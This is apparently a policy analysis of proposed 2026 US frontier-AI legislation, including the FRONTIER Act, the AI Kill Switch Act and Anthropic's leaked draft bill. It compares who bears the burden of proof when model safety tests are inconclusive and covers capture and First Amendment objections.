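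The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced in the House of Representatives on July 23, came out of that draft. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, became public the same day, shortly after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. It would require developers to be able to slow down or shut off their models and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Lieu's office.

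Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating another bill in September. It would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks and let the government block unsafe releases, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The negotiators hadn't agreed on how much power the government should have or who should run the tests.

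*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligence permanently and would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a process for reviewing models.

| Proposal | Who acts first | Who must show what | If evidence is unclear or officials are silent | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June executive order | Developer decides whether to submit a model | Nobody has to show anything | Release goes ahead | Voluntary |
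| White House Accord | Companies carry out their commitments | Nobody has to prove safety before release | Release goes ahead | Voluntary |
| Great American AI Act | Developer publishes a safety report | Developer must disclose risks and undergo audits | Release can follow disclosure | Draft that led to the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act | Developer publishes a report; Commerce may then step in | Commerce must show an imminent catastrophic risk | Release goes ahead, and any suspension lapses | Not passed; in a House committee in September |
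| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security issues an order | Department must judge that a system could do catastrophic harm | Model keeps running | Not passed |
| Senate draft | Government blocks a release | Government must judge the model unsafe, and the company can sue | Not settled | No text by mid-September |
| Sanders-Casar bill | New agency writes rules and reviews models | Developer must get through the review | Development stays paused | Not passed |

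The Sanders-Casar bill is the only one in the table under which official inaction would work against developers. If Congress created the agency but never gave it enough staff to write rules, the pause would continue. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, a definition broad enough that a prosecutor might apply it to models already on sale. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, so Feinberg's presumption of liberty would apply in full.

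An earlier Senate bill, from Josh Hawley, falls between these approaches. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025), it would make testing by the Department of Energy compulsory and fine developers at least $1 million a day if they refuse. This is milder than requiring developers to pass the tests. Europe's chemicals law similarly requires companies to submit data but does not require the data to be reassuring.

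Congress has been slow to pass AI bills. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by September 17. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in committee that month. Any bill that hasn't passed will lapse when this Congress ends in January. Democrats will then control both chambers. Parekh (2026) reports in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* that Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill, although it would need the president's signature.

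When Congress does nothing, developers can release models under whatever rules the states have made. In *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid*, Arnold and Amdur (2026) argue that Congress should take charge because AI is central to national security and foreign relations. But a federal law can also remove state protections. The FRONTIER Act would override the California, New York and Illinois laws on catastrophic-risk reporting and audits, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

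### An inconclusive test under the FRONTIER Act

Commerce could suspend a model only after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk is imminent if it is "present or impending". Officials would therefore have to find that the risk already exists or is about to arise, but they would not need proof that an attack was about to happen.

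The bill also excludes weapons-related help that people could get from public sources. This exclusion is close to the marginal-risk test that the seventeen researchers wanted. A regulator worried about the hypothetical model would have to consider what a novice could learn from the internet alone.

The Secretary would first issue a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination and lasts up to 45 days. The developer normally gets a chance to respond or fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger is too urgent. To keep the model off the market for longer, the Secretary must make a written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days and needs a new finding for each renewal. If the provisional order lapses before the Secretary issues a final order, the Secretary can't issue another provisional order without materially different facts.

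A developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to decide the request. If both used all their time, only five days would remain to issue a final order. A three-month test would finish after the deadline for that order.

At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The government therefore bears the burden of proof, but the standard may be low. Federal contracting rules use the same phrase to mean enough information to support a reasonable belief. If courts read the bill the same way, Commerce might be able to hold back the hypothetical model for 45 days on credible but inconclusive evidence. A final order would be much harder to justify if the evidence had not improved. On that reading, the bill would allow a short precautionary delay within a liberty-first default.

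Commerce also has to learn of a possible danger in time to act. Developers must publish a report on a new model's risks by the time they release it, so officials might first read about the inconclusive tests on release day. The very largest developers must also hire a licensed outside verifier. The verifier must alert the Secretary within 72 hours of concluding that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, but has no such duty if it can't tell whether the model is dangerous. An order would cover modified versions of the model, but would have little effect on people who had already downloaded the weights.

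Unlike the Secretary, the verifiers assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. The release threshold in the earlier examples comes from the same comparison, so a verifier could conclude that a 6 percent chance of danger is too high when the threshold is 5 percent. Commerce would still need to find an imminent catastrophic risk before it could use its emergency power.

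*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, observes that it would inform the government of many incidents but let it act only on large ones. Developers would have to report losing control of a model even if nobody was hurt. Officials would therefore learn of incidents like those of 2026, but those caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so officials could suspend a model over one only if they treated it as evidence of a much larger danger. In August one of the bill's sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, was already seeking to add rules on containing models, as Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*.

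The bill covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and officials could raise that threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to train equally dangerous models with less computation, the law would not cover those models until Congress amended it.

### Anthropic's listed violations and leaked draft

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares two company proposals from June. OpenAI proposed an evaluator with no power to block a release. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed that the government be able to block or reverse a release.

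Anthropic's plan is less strict than that suggests. Anthropic (2026) lists several ways to limit the agency in its Advanced AI Framework. Under one option, which it calls "cabined discretion", the agency could not act on its own view of the danger. It could act only if it identified one of four violations:

- The developer had not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
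- The evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly.
- The developer's assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards in place.

Release would stay lawful until the agency found a violation. An inconclusive report on the hypothetical model would not meet the fourth condition, since the evaluator found no significant risk. But the agency might decide that three weeks was too short for a proper evaluation. So officials could respond under this option when results are inconclusive because the testing was rushed, but not when they are inconclusive because nobody has a good enough test. Another option would require the agency to sue for any remedy instead of imposing it directly.

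In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had shown to lawmakers. The 37-page document never mentions Anthropic, and Rijo could not confirm who wrote it, but a company spokesperson confirmed the draft to TechCrunch, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The bill would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53, and require an outside evaluation every 180 days. To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court in Washington, which could suspend the model for an initial 45 days.

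Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that this would make it very hard to stop a dangerous model. The court would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators, and it would have to consider how a suspension would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available, so a judge who followed it literally would weigh only the harm from suspending it.

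The draft would also stop state courts from suspending models because of catastrophic risk, so it might protect the public less than existing law does. But Hashim considers its rules on security, containment failures and AI that automates AI research better than the FRONTIER Act's. After the backlash, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

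### How Amodei's position changed

Amodei has supported three different kinds of rule since 2023, and he explains each change by what people knew at the time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he recalls that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic already thought AI might one day help make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but nobody knew what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. Like Dickinson, he cites Hayek on how little regulators know. A detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks, so Anthropic supported transparency rules, which would produce evidence for better laws later.

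By June 2026, he thought the evidence now existed. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that he believed had proved that leading models endanger cybersecurity. He now compared AI to airplanes and proposed that outside experts test the most powerful models and that the government block or reverse the release of any that don't meet high safety standards.

In November, Amodei called for legislation to slow AI development. Under the plan, as Parekh summarizes it, the government could stop a company from training or releasing a model, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies much as bank examiners do. Companies would also have to wait before using a new model to help build the next one, and Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days. Parekh reports in an earlier issue that Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait and delayed the first stage of training its next model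 by at least six weeks.

These changes are all consistent with the principle that restrictions should grow as the danger becomes clearer. The evidence was strongest for cyberattacks, but in June Amodei wanted the power to cover biological weapons and loss of control as well. His statement that biological risks "may soon follow" is a forecast, so someone who accepts the evidence about hacking could still ask for better evidence about pathogens. But a government that waited for equally clear proof of each danger would get that proof from attacks.

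The November plan could also change the default. Amodei now wants an agency to block models that reach certain levels of ability without matching safeguards. Parekh calls this close to a "license to train", because the agency could act even without an imminent risk. Once a model reached the threshold, the developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. But the hypothetical developer's testers couldn't tell whether its model had reached a dangerous level. The model would therefore need strong safeguards before release if the developer had to prove it was below that level, but not if the agency had to prove it had reached it.

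On the same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Parekh notes that they specified no role for government and no means of enforcement, so a company would decide for itself how to interpret an inconclusive test.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has bent regulation to serve itself instead of the public, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). *Amodei Says, 'Regulate Me, Please!'* (2026), in the conservative Patriot Post, asks who would benefit most from the rules Amodei proposes. On the left, Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to deny that AI needs regulation, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

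A common objection to licensing is that it protects established firms from startups. This objection applies only weakly to the current proposals because they mostly exempt small companies. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would require an outside verifier only for developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

Companies might also welcome regulation because they expect a weak regulator, and the leaked draft supports this explanation better. Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and developers could choose and pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, predicts that auditors would compete to offer the "least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. Hashim thinks Anthropic was mainly protecting itself from an executive branch that had already targeted it. If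 so, Anthropic acted partly out of fear of arbitrary power, which is also one of Howard's reasons for opposing a licensing board.

The FRONTIER Act would license verifiers and require them to be independent of the industry. But it would also protect them from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so a careless verifier would mainly risk losing its license. Rules like these deserve more scrutiny than their supporters' motives, because a verifier that depends on the developer's goodwill has a reason to call inconclusive results reassuring.

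### Free speech and a license to release

An American licensing law could also fail in court. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. That reasoning applies less clearly to model weights, which people neither write nor read. A developer could argue that publishing weights lets researchers study and discuss a model, and that users have a right to receive the information it produces.

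If judges accepted this, requiring a license would be a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before it is published. Courts rarely allow that. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which concerned a state board that licensed films, the Supreme Court held that the censor must go to court promptly and prove that the law does not protect the film. Applying that rule to AI would reverse a precautionary default. The government would carry the burden of proof, so the developer couldn't lose simply because the evidence was unclear.

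Safety advocates most dislike the leaked draft's requirement that Commerce go to court before it can stop a model, but that requirement is also the feature that best fits the *Freedman* rule. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could issue an order without first going to court, and with one exception no court could review a provisional order until a final one replaced it. That procedure would give officials time to act on uncertain evidence, but it would be easier to challenge if releasing a model counts as speech.

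The government has a stronger case when it regulates what software does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted the program's function. A rule to stop AI agents from breaking into computers is similar, but a rule against a model that explains how to grow a virus is closer to banning a book, because the danger comes from what users learn.

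An American court faced a comparable problem in 1979, when the government sued to stop The Progressive, a magazine, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The judge wasn't sure that the article would help anyone build one, but he temporarily blocked it because wrongly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear war, while wrongly blocking it would only limit a freedom. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. The judge's reasoning would support delaying the hypothetical model, but the outcome shows that a delay achieves little once the same information is available elsewhere.

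Even transparency rules can conflict with the First Amendment, which also limits the government's power to make people speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they handled content such as hate speech. Test results are more factual and less political than those reports, so a law like SB 53 should be easier to defend.

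### What an agency would have to justify

A president probably couldn't create a licensing requirement without Congress. According to a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, no existing statute mentions limits on training AI, so a president would have to stretch an emergency law. The Supreme Court rejected one such attempt in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), holding that an economic emergency statute did not authorize tariffs. It had also held in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide a question of great economic and political importance. Which AI models Americans may use is very likely such a question.

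Even with clear permission, an agency could still face disputes over what the licensing law means. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges decide for themselves what an unclear statute means, so a court would interpret words like "material" and "imminent" without having to accept the agency's reading. The benzene decision is a warning because the Court relied on its own reading of the law to require a finding of significant risk. If Congress wants developers to wait when tests are inconclusive, the licensing law should state that insufficient evidence is itself a reason to refuse, as the 2016 chemicals law does.

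Courts give agencies some room on scientific questions. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), a case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court held that judges should defer most to an agency when it makes predictions at the frontiers of science. The FRONTIER Act would preserve much of that deference, because a court could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. The leaked draft would remove that deference by having the judge decide everything afresh. The same inconclusive test report could therefore be enough to hold back a model under the FRONTIER Act but not under the leaked draft.
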